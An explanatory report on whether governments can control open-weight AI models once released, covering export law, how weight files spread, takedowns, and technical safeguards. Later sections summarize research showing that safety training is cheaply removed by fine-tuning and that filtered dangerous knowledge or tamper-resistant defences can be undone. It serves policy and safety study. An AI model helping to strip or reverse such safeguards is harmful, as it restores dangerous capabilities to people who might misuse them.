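# Can national-security rules reach open-weight AI models that have already been released?

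## Open weights, hosted models and the kinds of rule that apply to them

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers set during training, and run the model on their own machines. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot release powerful models this way, as does Mistral in France. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, keep their strongest models on servers they control and sell access over the internet.

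Open-weight models worry governments because they come with no conditions attached. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use such a model however they like, including for cyberattacks. By the time officials decide a model is dangerous, people in many countries may already have it. A government's options then depend on the law and on who has the files.

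### Weights and what comes with them

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long calculation, and the weights are the numbers in that calculation. During training, the developer runs the model on a huge number of examples and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The values of the weights determine how the model behaves, according to a 2024 report on open models by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency. Many open models run on a laptop, but others are far too large for an ordinary computer. The Kimi model that Moonshot released in the summer of 2026 has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to a July article in Tech Policy Press, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each.

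Developers usually release an open-weight model on a site such as Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. The model's page offers the weight files, along with the code and settings needed to run the model. It also includes a licence, which sets the developer's terms for copying and use, and often a model card, which gives the model's technical details, intended uses and test results. The training data is usually missing, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the term "open-source" for such models.

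Running the model requires only the weights and the code. The licence is a legal promise, and the files still work for someone who breaks it. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use but whose models were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

Whoever has the weights can also change them. Further training on new data (fine-tuning) can teach the model a language or specialist skill, or remove the safeguards its developer put in. Quantization stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on smaller machines, and merging combines several models into one. Each method produces a derivative, and NTIA found that making one typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a new model. A rule that names one model therefore has to address which altered copies still count as that model.

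### Who holds the copy and who can stop its use

A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and users never receive its weights. They send prompts and get answers back, and the provider can log the exchange, refuse a customer or switch the model off.

The clearest demonstration so far came on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known software flaws. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the outcome as a global kill switch. According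 to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the shutdown affected hundreds of millions of people. Tech Policy Press reported in July that Commerce had eased the block.

Such a letter would not work for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot shut off copies running on other people's machines and usually does not know who those people are. NTIA concluded that developers who publish weights "cannot rescind access" to them and cannot moderate what users do.

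Some cases fall between open and hosted, and whether someone can stop a model depends on which copy is involved. A developer may give weights only to a group of vetted researchers, in which case it at least knows whom to ask for them back. A cloud company may run an open-weight model for paying customers who never download it. For those customers the model is in effect hosted, and the company can cut them off, but it has no control over copies on a rival's servers or a student's hard drive. A developer may also publish a base model and build a closed consumer product on top of it.

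### Export controls in plain terms

Much of the American argument is about export-control law, which uses some terms differently from ordinary English. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US export rules for civilian goods and for goods with both civilian and military uses.

BIS's *Part 772* defines an *item* as any commodity, software or technology, so a file can be an item just as a crate of chips can. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the rules, gives *export* two main meanings. The first is sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, including over a network. The second is the *deemed export*, in which someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If a company shows a controlled design to a French engineer in its California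 office, the law treats the design as exported to France. BIS's *Deemed exports* guidance excludes naturalized citizens and permanent residents from this rule.

In export law, a *licence* is permission from BIS for a particular export. It is unrelated to the copyright licence on a download page. The EAR uses "release" to mean revealing technology or source code to a foreign person. Here, except in discussions of deemed exports, the word has its usual AI meaning of publishing a model.

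An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Whether it needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first holding a public rulemaking. The June letter to Anthropic was one of these.

Rozenshtein considers model weights the easy case for this scheme because they are "the actual technology item itself". In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule gave certain model weights their own entry, 4E091, on the Commerce Control List, the BIS list of controlled items. The letter E marks the entry as technology rather than software. BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, but the online text of the EAR still contained references to 4E091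 in August 2026.

Export rules are harder to apply to hosted models. The same Harvard Law Review essay argues that it is "a considerable stretch" to call a prompt and reply a release of technology, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. The government will probably respond that a rival can ask a model many questions and train its own model on the replies, a process called distillation, and that this comes close to taking the technology itself. A lawsuit filed on June 23 disputes the government's position. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

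Export law is better suited to model weights than to remote access, but the EAR's exclusion for published software generally covers weights that a developer has already published. One letter was enough to apply export law to remote access, even though it is poorly suited to it.

### What a rule can act on

"Regulating open-weight models" can mean quite different things, depending on what the rule acts on.

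A rule may apply to the *release*, when the developer makes the weights public. It might require safety tests or a licence first, or forbid publication above some level of capability. Özcan and colleagues propose allowing developers to open a model only after a rigorous risk assessment. Because open models are difficult to monitor after release, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly directs their developers towards safeguards before release, along with clear documentation for those who will build on the model.

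A rule may instead apply to the *file*, whoever has it and wherever it is, as the 4E091 entry did. For weights produced abroad with controlled American chips, BIS added a note that extended the control to versions someone had since fine-tuned or quantized. A duty to delete a model or a ban on possessing it would also apply to the file.

Lastly, a rule may apply to *later conduct*: storing the weights for download, running the model for customers, selling products that contain it, using it in a bank or buying it for a ministry. In the 2026 dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, ideas discussed in Washington included liability for companies that host Chinese models. A September article in Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table". Many general laws also apply to later conduct. For example, a statute against breaking into computers applies to the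 intruder whether the intruder used an open model, a hosted one or none at all.

The choice matters because these rules bind different people. A release rule binds developers, who are few and easy to identify, though many of them are in China or Europe. A conduct rule binds hosts and business users, many of whom have offices and assets within a government's reach. A rule about the file binds everyone who has a copy, including people officials could not identify.

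### A model released in January and a rule passed in June

The rules also differ in timing. A *prospective restriction* binds only releases made after it takes effect. A *retrospective restriction* targets models already released, even if it governs only their continued hosting or use. A *retroactive rule* is narrower and attaches new legal consequences to acts completed before the rule existed. Courts are most suspicious of retroactive rules and have specific tests for identifying them.

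*Withdrawal* ends further supply of a model but leaves existing copies where they are. *Recall* means getting those copies back or disabling them. Anthropic wrote of "recalling" Fable 5, but its customers had no copies to return. Withdrawing a hosted model achieves everything a recall could, so the distinction matters only once the weights are out.

Suppose an American company publishes the weights of a model named Alder on January 10, and Congress later passes a rule that takes effect on June 1. On that date, a repository still offers the files, and a cloud company runs the model for paying customers. A hospital keeps a copy on its own server, a student in Jakarta has made a derivative, and a federal agency is considering buying software that contains Alder. The table gives five versions of the rule.

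| The June rule | Acts on | Kind of rule | What happens to Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one may publish the weights of a model this capable from June 1 | Release | Prospective | Nothing; the rule binds the company's next model |
| No repository may offer Alder for download from June 1 | Later conduct | Retrospective | Withdrawal from repositories that obey; existing copies remain |
| No company may run Alder for customers, and no agency may buy products containing it, from June 1 | Later conduct | Retrospective | Paid and official use shrinks; the hospital and the student carry on |
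| Everyone with a copy must delete it by July 1 | File | Retrospective | An attempted recall, which works only where people comply |
| Anyone who published such a model since January 1 must pay a fine | Release | Retroactive | Nothing; the company pays for a lawful act it had already finished |

The fine is more backward-looking than the deletion order, even though the order covers copies that people obtained lawfully. The order penalizes keeping a copy after July 1, so a holder can still avoid the penalty by deleting the file. The company can't avoid the fine by acting in June, because the fine is for what it did in January.

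Other cases depend on how the rule is worded. If someone uploads Alder to a new site in August, the publication ban covers the upload only if it counts as a new release rather than a continuation of the old one. The same question arises if the student's derivative first goes online in September. A legislature that anticipates such questions can settle them in the text, as BIS did with its note on fine-tuned weights.

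Suppose that BIS, rather than Congress, issued an export rule in June requiring a licence to send Alder abroad. The copy in Jakarta is already abroad, so the student needs no new shipment from the United States to keep using it. Later downloads from the repository would be exports in the ordinary sense, but BIS could require licences for them only if Alder were still subject to the EAR after five months in public.

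Whether national-security rules can reach a model like Alder is therefore both a legal and a practical question. The legal question is whether a government's statutes and constitution allow it to apply a given rule to weights that are already public. The practical question is whether the rule, if allowed, would change who can use the model and for what. The answers can differ. The June directive to Anthropic rested on contested law but took effect worldwide within hours, while a valid deletion order might leave most copies of Alder running.

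Sources disagree about whether such rules can work in practice. The July article in Tech Policy Press argued that no single kill switch exists, because Hugging Face hosts two million open models and most of the laboratories that publish the strongest ones are outside Washington's reach. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it but holds that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. NTIA gives this view some support. It observed that large and heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, whose owners a government can find. A model that fits on a laptop does not need a data centre, so the same rule could matter a good deal for a model of Kimi's size and hardly at all for a small one.

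## What happens to a model's files after release, and why they cannot be called back

How many copies of Alder a June order could remove depends on where the files have gone since January. On the first day, only one web page would have to be taken down. By June, there may be thousands of copies on machines that no one has listed, and many will no longer match any file the developer published.

### From one upload to many copies

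The developer first uploads the weight files to a host, usually Hugging Face. At this point, only the developer and the host have the model. The model's page shows who uploaded which files and when, with a checksum for each large file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Identical files have the same checksum, and changing a single number in a file changes its checksum. Taking the files down in the first minute would leave only the developer's own copy.

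When someone then downloads the model, the host sends a copy of the files and the connection closes. The files send nothing back, and the model runs just as well without an internet connection, so the developer has no switch like the one Anthropic used on Fable 5.

The record of who has the files also gets worse at this step. Hugging Face shows a download count for each model, but Friedman notes in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that it covers only the previous 30 days. It counts transfers and doesn't show who has the files now. The host's private logs may hold account names and internet addresses, though an address often leads only to a university or a cloud data centre. Anyone who has the files can also pass them on by hard drive without the host knowing. A takedown order at this stage stops new downloads from the page, but the hospital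 and the student in Jakarta keep their copies.

Some of those people put the files back online. A mirror is a complete copy on another page or host, with its own operator and logs, and it may be in another country. Mirrors are often lawful. Alibaba releases many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that gives everyone a permanent and irrevocable right to copy and share. A developer that regrets releasing a model under this licence has no copyright claim against the mirrors. A government would have to find every operator and order each one to remove its copy.

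Peer-to-peer networks need no host. With BitTorrent, the most common system, software splits a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads the pieces also sends them on to others. To download a file, a user needs only a magnet link, a line of text containing a code computed from the file's contents. The software uses this code to find people who have the file. A site called Pirate Face republishes open models this way, with checksums so that users can confirm that nobody has tampered with the files. Taking down the site would remove its links, but people could still share the copies they have.

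A torrent works only while the people sharing it online have a complete copy of the files between them, so Pirate Face's claim that its links "can never be taken down" is too strong. Unpopular torrents stop working when the last of those people leave. But anyone who kept the files can start sharing them again years later, and the old link will work.

### Copies that no longer match the original

Most people who run a large model at home use a compressed version. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up 54 gigabytes, which is too much for most home computers. Quantizing them, or storing them at lower precision, to 4 bits each reduces this to about 13.5 gigabytes, which a good laptop can handle. The most popular format for compressed models is GGUF, which packs a model and its settings into one file for llama.cpp, a free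 program that runs models on ordinary computers.

Volunteers do nearly all of this conversion work. Hugging Face analysed its own site in August 2026 and found 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). If Alibaba deleted its 54, the other 28,477 would still be online. Each has its own checksum, so a host that searched for exact copies of Alibaba's files would find none of them. However, quantization loses information, so someone with only the 4-bit file cannot rebuild the 16-bit original, and the compressed model usually performs slightly worse.

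Fine-tuning trains a model further and can produce two kinds of file. If the student in Jakarta retrains all of Alder's weights, the result is a complete new model that runs without the original. It costs less to leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on called an adapter. In the most common version, a large table of weights *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two much smaller tables. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the adapter contains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

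An adapter is useless without the model it was trained on. If Alder disappeared from every host, new users could still download its adapters but would have nothing to attach them to. Withdrawing a model therefore affects its adapters more than its complete derivatives, at least until someone posts the model again.

Merging makes it even harder to say where one model ends and another begins. The simplest method averages the weights of two models of the same design. Each new weight equals α*a* + (1 − α)*b*, where *a* and *b* are the corresponding weights in the two parents and α sets the mix. If Alder is one of the parents and α = 0.5, half of the mix comes from Alder, but the merged model's files may not share a single value with Alder's.

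Whoever uploads a derivative chooses its name, and on Hugging Face they can also tag the model they started from. Most counts of derivatives depend on those tags. An exact copy under a false name can still be identified by its checksum, but fine-tuning changes the checksum. If a fine-tuned model has a new name and no tag, someone would have to compare its weights with the original's or test how it behaves to identify it.

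Finally, companies build models into products. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, based the models in its Tinker service entirely on open weights, according to Hugging Face (2026). The AI Wire reports that most American releases above 100 billion parameters build on Chinese models. The company that makes such a product keeps a working copy of the model on its own servers or ships one to its customers, so removing the original from Hugging Face does not affect the product. The evidence of where the model came from is in contracts and engineers' notes.

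### How many downloads and derivatives there are

Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million public models by the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the company's latest survey. In September, programs that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories on the site (a repository is one project's page and files).

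Alibaba's Qwen is the largest family by most measures. In August, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported that Alibaba had told Bloomberg its open models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. The same article cites Hugging Face figures for 2026 of 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta. The lead is probably real, because *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) studied about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in the summer of 2025. The size of the lead is less certain, because the 3 billion figure comes from Alibaba itself.

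The counts of derivatives differ too. Constellation Research quotes the August figure directly from Hugging Face.

| Who counted | Reported in | Models derived from Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | March 2026 | More than 113,000, or more than 200,000 with every model tagged "Qwen" |
| Hugging Face, quoted by Constellation Research | August 2026 | 151,448 |
| Alibaba, quoted by Rai | August 2026 | More than 300,000 |
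| Hugging Face, reported by 凤凰网 | December 2026 | More than 170,000 |

In August, Hugging Face reported 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. Four months at that rate would add 22,000 to 26,000 and bring the total to between 173,000 and 177,000, consistent with its December figure. Alibaba may have reached its higher number by using a looser definition or counting derivatives on other websites. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives in August.

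Individual models also spread quickly. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on September 4, 2026, had 410,100 recorded downloads within its first weeks, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models. By late November, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had reached 2.44 million downloads and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B had reached 1.25 million.

Nobody, including the developer, knows how many people hold a copy of a popular model, because these download counts can be too high or too low. The AI Wire reports that users downloaded one small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 1.55 billion times in seven months, or about 7 million times a day. The model helps search engines compare sentences, and most of those downloads must come from automated systems that fetch it again each time they start. Hugging Face acknowledges that such systems inflate the counts for small models. The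 counts can also be too low, because a company may download a model once and copy it to a thousand of its own machines. The August analysis also left out private deployments.

### The chance that every copy disappears

Suppose a government orders everyone who has Alder to delete it. Assume for now that each of the *n* holders obeys independently with probability *c*. The chance that no copy survives is *c* to the power *n*, and the expected number of surviving copies is *n*(1 − *c*). With 1,000 holders and 99% compliance, about 10 copies survive, and the chance that none do is about 0.004%.

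| Holders | Share who delete | Copies expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 410,100 | 99.9% | 410 | Effectively zero |

The last row treats each early download of GLM-5.3 as a separate holder, which is surely wrong, but the result would hardly change if the true number were a tenth as large. For a 50% chance of eliminating every copy, the share of holders who disobey can be no more than about 0.69/*n*, where *n* is the number of holders. With 1,000 holders, 99.93% would have to comply. No government could expect that level of compliance from people it cannot identify, many of them in other countries.

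A few surviving copies are enough to spread a model again, because a copied file is as good as the original and costs almost nothing to make. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the 54 gigabytes of Qwen3.8-27B take about seven minutes to send, and the 2.8 terabytes of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take a little over six hours. If everyone with a copy gave it to one new person each day, a single copy would become 1,024 after ten days and more than a million after twenty.

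The programmer who writes as antirez argues that even the largest closed models take up a few terabytes, so one person with access and bad intentions could leak one. Developers of closed models can limit who has access, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can share it.

Not every holder who kept a copy would share it, though. A hospital, for example, might simply have forgotten about a backup disk. Suppose only one in ten of the remaining holders would put the files back online. With 1,000 original holders and 99% compliance, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of both keeping a copy and sharing it. The chance that at least one does so is about 63%, which is much better for the government than near-certain failure. With 10,000 holders, however, the chance rises above 99.99%. One in ten may also be too low, since people who defy a deletion order on principle seem more likely than others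 to share.

The assumption that holders act independently also matters, and it can mislead in both directions. Suppose one cloud company stores all 1,000 copies and has a 99% chance of obeying. The expected number of surviving copies is still 10, but the chance that none survives is now 99%, because the company deletes either everything or nothing. Models too large for most people to store at home come closer to this case.

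Differences between holders, by contrast, make complete deletion less likely. If each holder has their own probability of deleting, the chance that no copy survives is the product of those probabilities. For a given average, the product is largest when they are all equal, so the simple formula overestimates the chance of complete deletion when holders differ. One holder who is certain to refuse reduces the product to zero, even if the other 999 are certain to obey. A popular model will almost certainly have at least one such holder, whether a hobbyist who collects models, a criminal or a foreign military laboratory.

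The formula also treats *n* as fixed, but people keep copying the model while the government drafts its order, and the announcement may prompt others to download it before the deadline. Some holders will delete the copy they remember and miss one in a backup. The chance of complete removal is therefore lower than the figures in the table.

### What past takedowns achieved

The best-known case is LLaMA, the first of Meta's Llama language models, which Meta never meant to publish. On February 24, 2023, Meta offered it to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the entire package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Users soon uploaded the model to Hugging Face and GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and Meta filed takedown requests.

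Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, Meta had approved each recipient, and its licence gave it grounds to complain about copies. But a takedown request to GitHub or Hugging Face could not remove the torrents, and CyberScoop reported that several of them made the model easy to download. Someone proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page. The access controls failed because they depended on every approved recipient keeping the files private.

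A case from November 2026 is in some ways a better test of whether files can be called back, because hardly anyone had a reason to keep them. A security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public models on Hugging Face and found five repositories with hidden malicious code, including a program that gives an attacker control of a Windows computer. One account had uploaded two of the models on November 22 and 24, and the researcher published the findings on November 27. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but by then they had 2,428 downloads in total (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). One copy was still available from Ollama, another popular source of models for home computers.

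Hugging Face had good reason to act, but it could not delete the files from the machines of people who had already downloaded them, and its decision did not bind Ollama. A national-security order against a model that people like and use would meet much more resistance.

A host that removes one model does not always remove similar ones from its own site either. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks. A month later, Stokel-Walker (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026) found another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader on the site.

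In each of these cases, the takedown removed particular pages but left other copies in circulation. Nothing in the cases suggests that Meta or Hugging Face recovered copies from people who had already downloaded the files. The cases are weaker evidence about how much harder the files became to find, and a government might consider making them harder to find worthwhile in itself.

### Whether withdrawal slows casual users

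Defenders of withdrawal can argue that it doesn't need to reach every copy, because most people get models from a few well-known places and many will give up if the usual page is gone. Downloads are certainly concentrated. Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that the 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. By August, according to The AI Wire, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Removing a few pages could therefore disrupt a lot of use, at least for a while.

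Many users also rely on one host, Hugging Face, more than they may realize. Software often fetches a model automatically from its address there. If the page vanished, programs without a saved copy would fail the next time they started. The non-profit laboratory Ai2 (2026) is expanding its storage on the site to nearly two petabytes (2,000 terabytes). Few volunteers could offer free downloads on that scale.

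Storage is less of an obstacle. The November security scan found 226,310 GGUF repositories containing 2.56 petabytes of weights, an average of about 11 gigabytes each. The whole collection would fit on 128 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, which a small company could afford. The traffic from millions of downloads is the expensive part, but peer-to-peer networks spread that cost among their users.

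The figures also show how easily users could switch to another page. Independent developers, many of whom compress and repost other people's models, accounted for 17% of Hugging Face downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. Someone who wants a Qwen model for a laptop may never visit Alibaba's page, and might not notice if Alibaba withdrew its own files. Hugging Face could remove far more copies, because it also hosts most of the reposted versions, but it would need a way to find the mislabelled ones. Nvidia, one of the largest companies in the United States, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, so it may soon decide whether to remove these copies.

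Concentration figures can't settle whether the reply is right, because they show where people go when the usual page is available. A more direct test would compare weekly downloads of a model and its copies before and after its developer withdrew it. If the total fell and stayed low, withdrawal would have reduced casual use, but if downloads of the copies rose to fill the gap, it would have achieved little. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, released weekly download histories for 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, which could support such a study.

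Withdrawing a model's files is more likely to stop legitimate users than criminals. A hospital or a bank will stop looking when the official page disappears, while a criminal group will probably spend an hour finding a torrent. A ban on American companies using open models would have the same weakness to a greater degree. In a July 2026 statement from Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such a ban would not reduce misuse because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The law firm Mishcon de Reya accepts in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that restricting weights makes things harder for less skilled attackers, but it sees little effect on anyone who can train a model or steal one. The strongest case for withdrawal is therefore that even an hour's delay might deter impulsive or unskilled people from misusing a model.

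The delay matters most in the first days after release. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. The June order against Alder would come 20 weeks after publication, by which time most people who wanted the model would already have it. Small models that other software depends on are an exception. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models in the August analysis dated from 2022, and withdrawing one would still disrupt users years after its release.

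## Technical designs meant to keep control after release

By June, Alder's developer can do little about the copies people already have. In January, when it could still change the files, it could have left dangerous knowledge out of the model, trained the model to resist modification, or locked part of it behind a key. Some researchers would instead put the controls in the chips that run models.

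Ordinary safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, offer little protection once anyone can fine-tune the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment that undid a hosted OpenAI model's safety training for less than $0.20. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel), Hugging Face offers thousands of open models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose release OpenAI had delayed for extra safety testing.

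### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that refuses to discuss a subject may still contain a lot of information about it. With data filtering, developers try to prevent the model from learning the subject at all by removing texts about it, such as those on dangerous viruses, before training starts. Anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge then has to train the model on it.

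O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before training some of the models, they searched the data for documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons. The stricter filter removed all of these documents, about 8% of the main training set. A less strict version used a second program to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

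The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions on related but harmless biology. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. On other subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using 305 million tokens over 10,000 updates to their weights. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

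That much training costs only about $50 in computing, however, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that someone could reverse the filter for less than $100. The paper treats 10,000 steps as roughly enough to restore the lost knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as resistant for the whole run. The disagreement matters little for policy, because even ten times as much training would cost only about $500.

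O'Brien and colleagues expect the training material to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than the computing. The harmless dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering is therefore most useful when the missing knowledge is scarce, because an attacker can download anything that is already public.

Maiwald and colleagues studied such a case in protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins and which biologists use to predict the effects of mutations. They trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the data. Removing the viral proteins made the larger models clearly worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. But most of the missing sequences are public, and further training on them restored nearly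 all of the lost performance.

| Model size (parameters) | Computing needed to restore performance | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–$79 |

An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. The paper gives the dollar cost for the largest model, and the other two costs assume the same price for computing. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. That might deter a hobbyist but not a company or government. But nobody has tested filtering at that size, and language models may behave differently.

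The evidence on model size is mixed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. But larger models needed less retraining to recover, relative to their original training, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in proteins. Rathi and Radford also warn that a very large model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses.

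A model can also learn about a subject from material that seems unrelated. *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests for models of genetic sequences, evaluated one model trained on no viral sequences. That model was still competitive with the best models at classifying viruses, probably because the genomes of other organisms contain remnants of old viral infections.

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models answered well. An additional safeguard prevented this, but a combined attack defeated every defence they tested. They point out that someone who can find such a passage may not need the model's help. Filtering also seems to work better for specific facts than for general behaviour, such as writing abusive text. It may be less useful against cyberattacks, because attackers and ordinary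 programmers need many of the same skills.

### Training a model to resist modification

In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attacker who retrains the model, then adjusts the weights so that the safeguards survive. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) reported that one such method, TAR, could withstand hundreds of steps of hostile retraining.

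Independent tests have been less encouraging. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It searched for the most damaging settings for each attack, but counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model's worst result was above 0.74. TAR reduced the worst result by 0.12, but even before any attack the defended model scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the original model.

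The way developers test their own defences may explain some of the difference. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best result is resistance to several hundred steps.

Some defences help against weak attacks. In one *TamperBench* experiment, a carefully tuned defence reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness score after a mild attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, every model in that experiment scored 0.82 or higher with every defence. Tamper-resistant training might still be useful to companies that adapt a model for ordinary work, since Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards.

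A newer method, PATCHER, simulates much longer attacks and saves computing power by reusing each one for several rounds of defence. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested it mainly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. After further training on one hostile dataset, the PATCHER-trained model complied with 18% of harmful requests, compared with 56% for a conventionally trained version. With another dataset, the figures were 71% and 76%. PATCHER outperformed the earlier defences it was compared with, but how much it helped depended heavily on the attacker's training data.

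This approach may also have a mathematical limit. Many defences work by slowing any later training. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied a broad class of these defences, including one of their own. They proved that a sufficiently knowledgeable attacker can restore the normal training speed with overhead that grows only in proportion to the model's size. They conclude that stronger protection will require methods that don't rely on slowing training.

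### Keys and expiry dates

A developer can also publish files that don't work properly without a key. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a format that encrypts each table of weights separately, so a stolen file is useless to someone without the keys. The format is meant for closed models that a company has to send to customers.

Other schemes leave the file readable but make some of its numbers wrong. In *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026), certain values in the model need a correction of 1/α. The owner splits this correction into two factors, *r*₁ in the file and *r*₂ in the user's key, so that *r*₁ × *r*₂ = 1/α. If the correction is 6, for example, the file might contain 2 and the key 3. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) instead changes a small number of important weights, and the key lists their positions and original values.

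Keys of this kind control who can start using a model, but access is hard to revoke later. An authorized user can pass the key to someone else and may be able to save an unlocked copy, which leaves the developer with the same problem as any published file. *LoREnc* (2026) tries to prevent this by keeping the keys in a secure environment and never sending part of the original weights to the user's device. Its protection depends on that environment staying secure. A model that nobody can use without the developer's permission is also no longer open-weight in the usual sense.

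Two designs are meant to keep most of a model open while restricting some of its abilities. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026), everyone downloads the same weights and can run a public version. Software can use a key to rearrange the weights into a version with additional, restricted abilities. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) puts knowledge of a sensitive topic in a separate module, which the developer can leave out. The modular design seems safer for publication because the developer never has to release the sensitive module. With the other design, everyone already has the restricted abilities in locked form, and a leaked key could unlock them.

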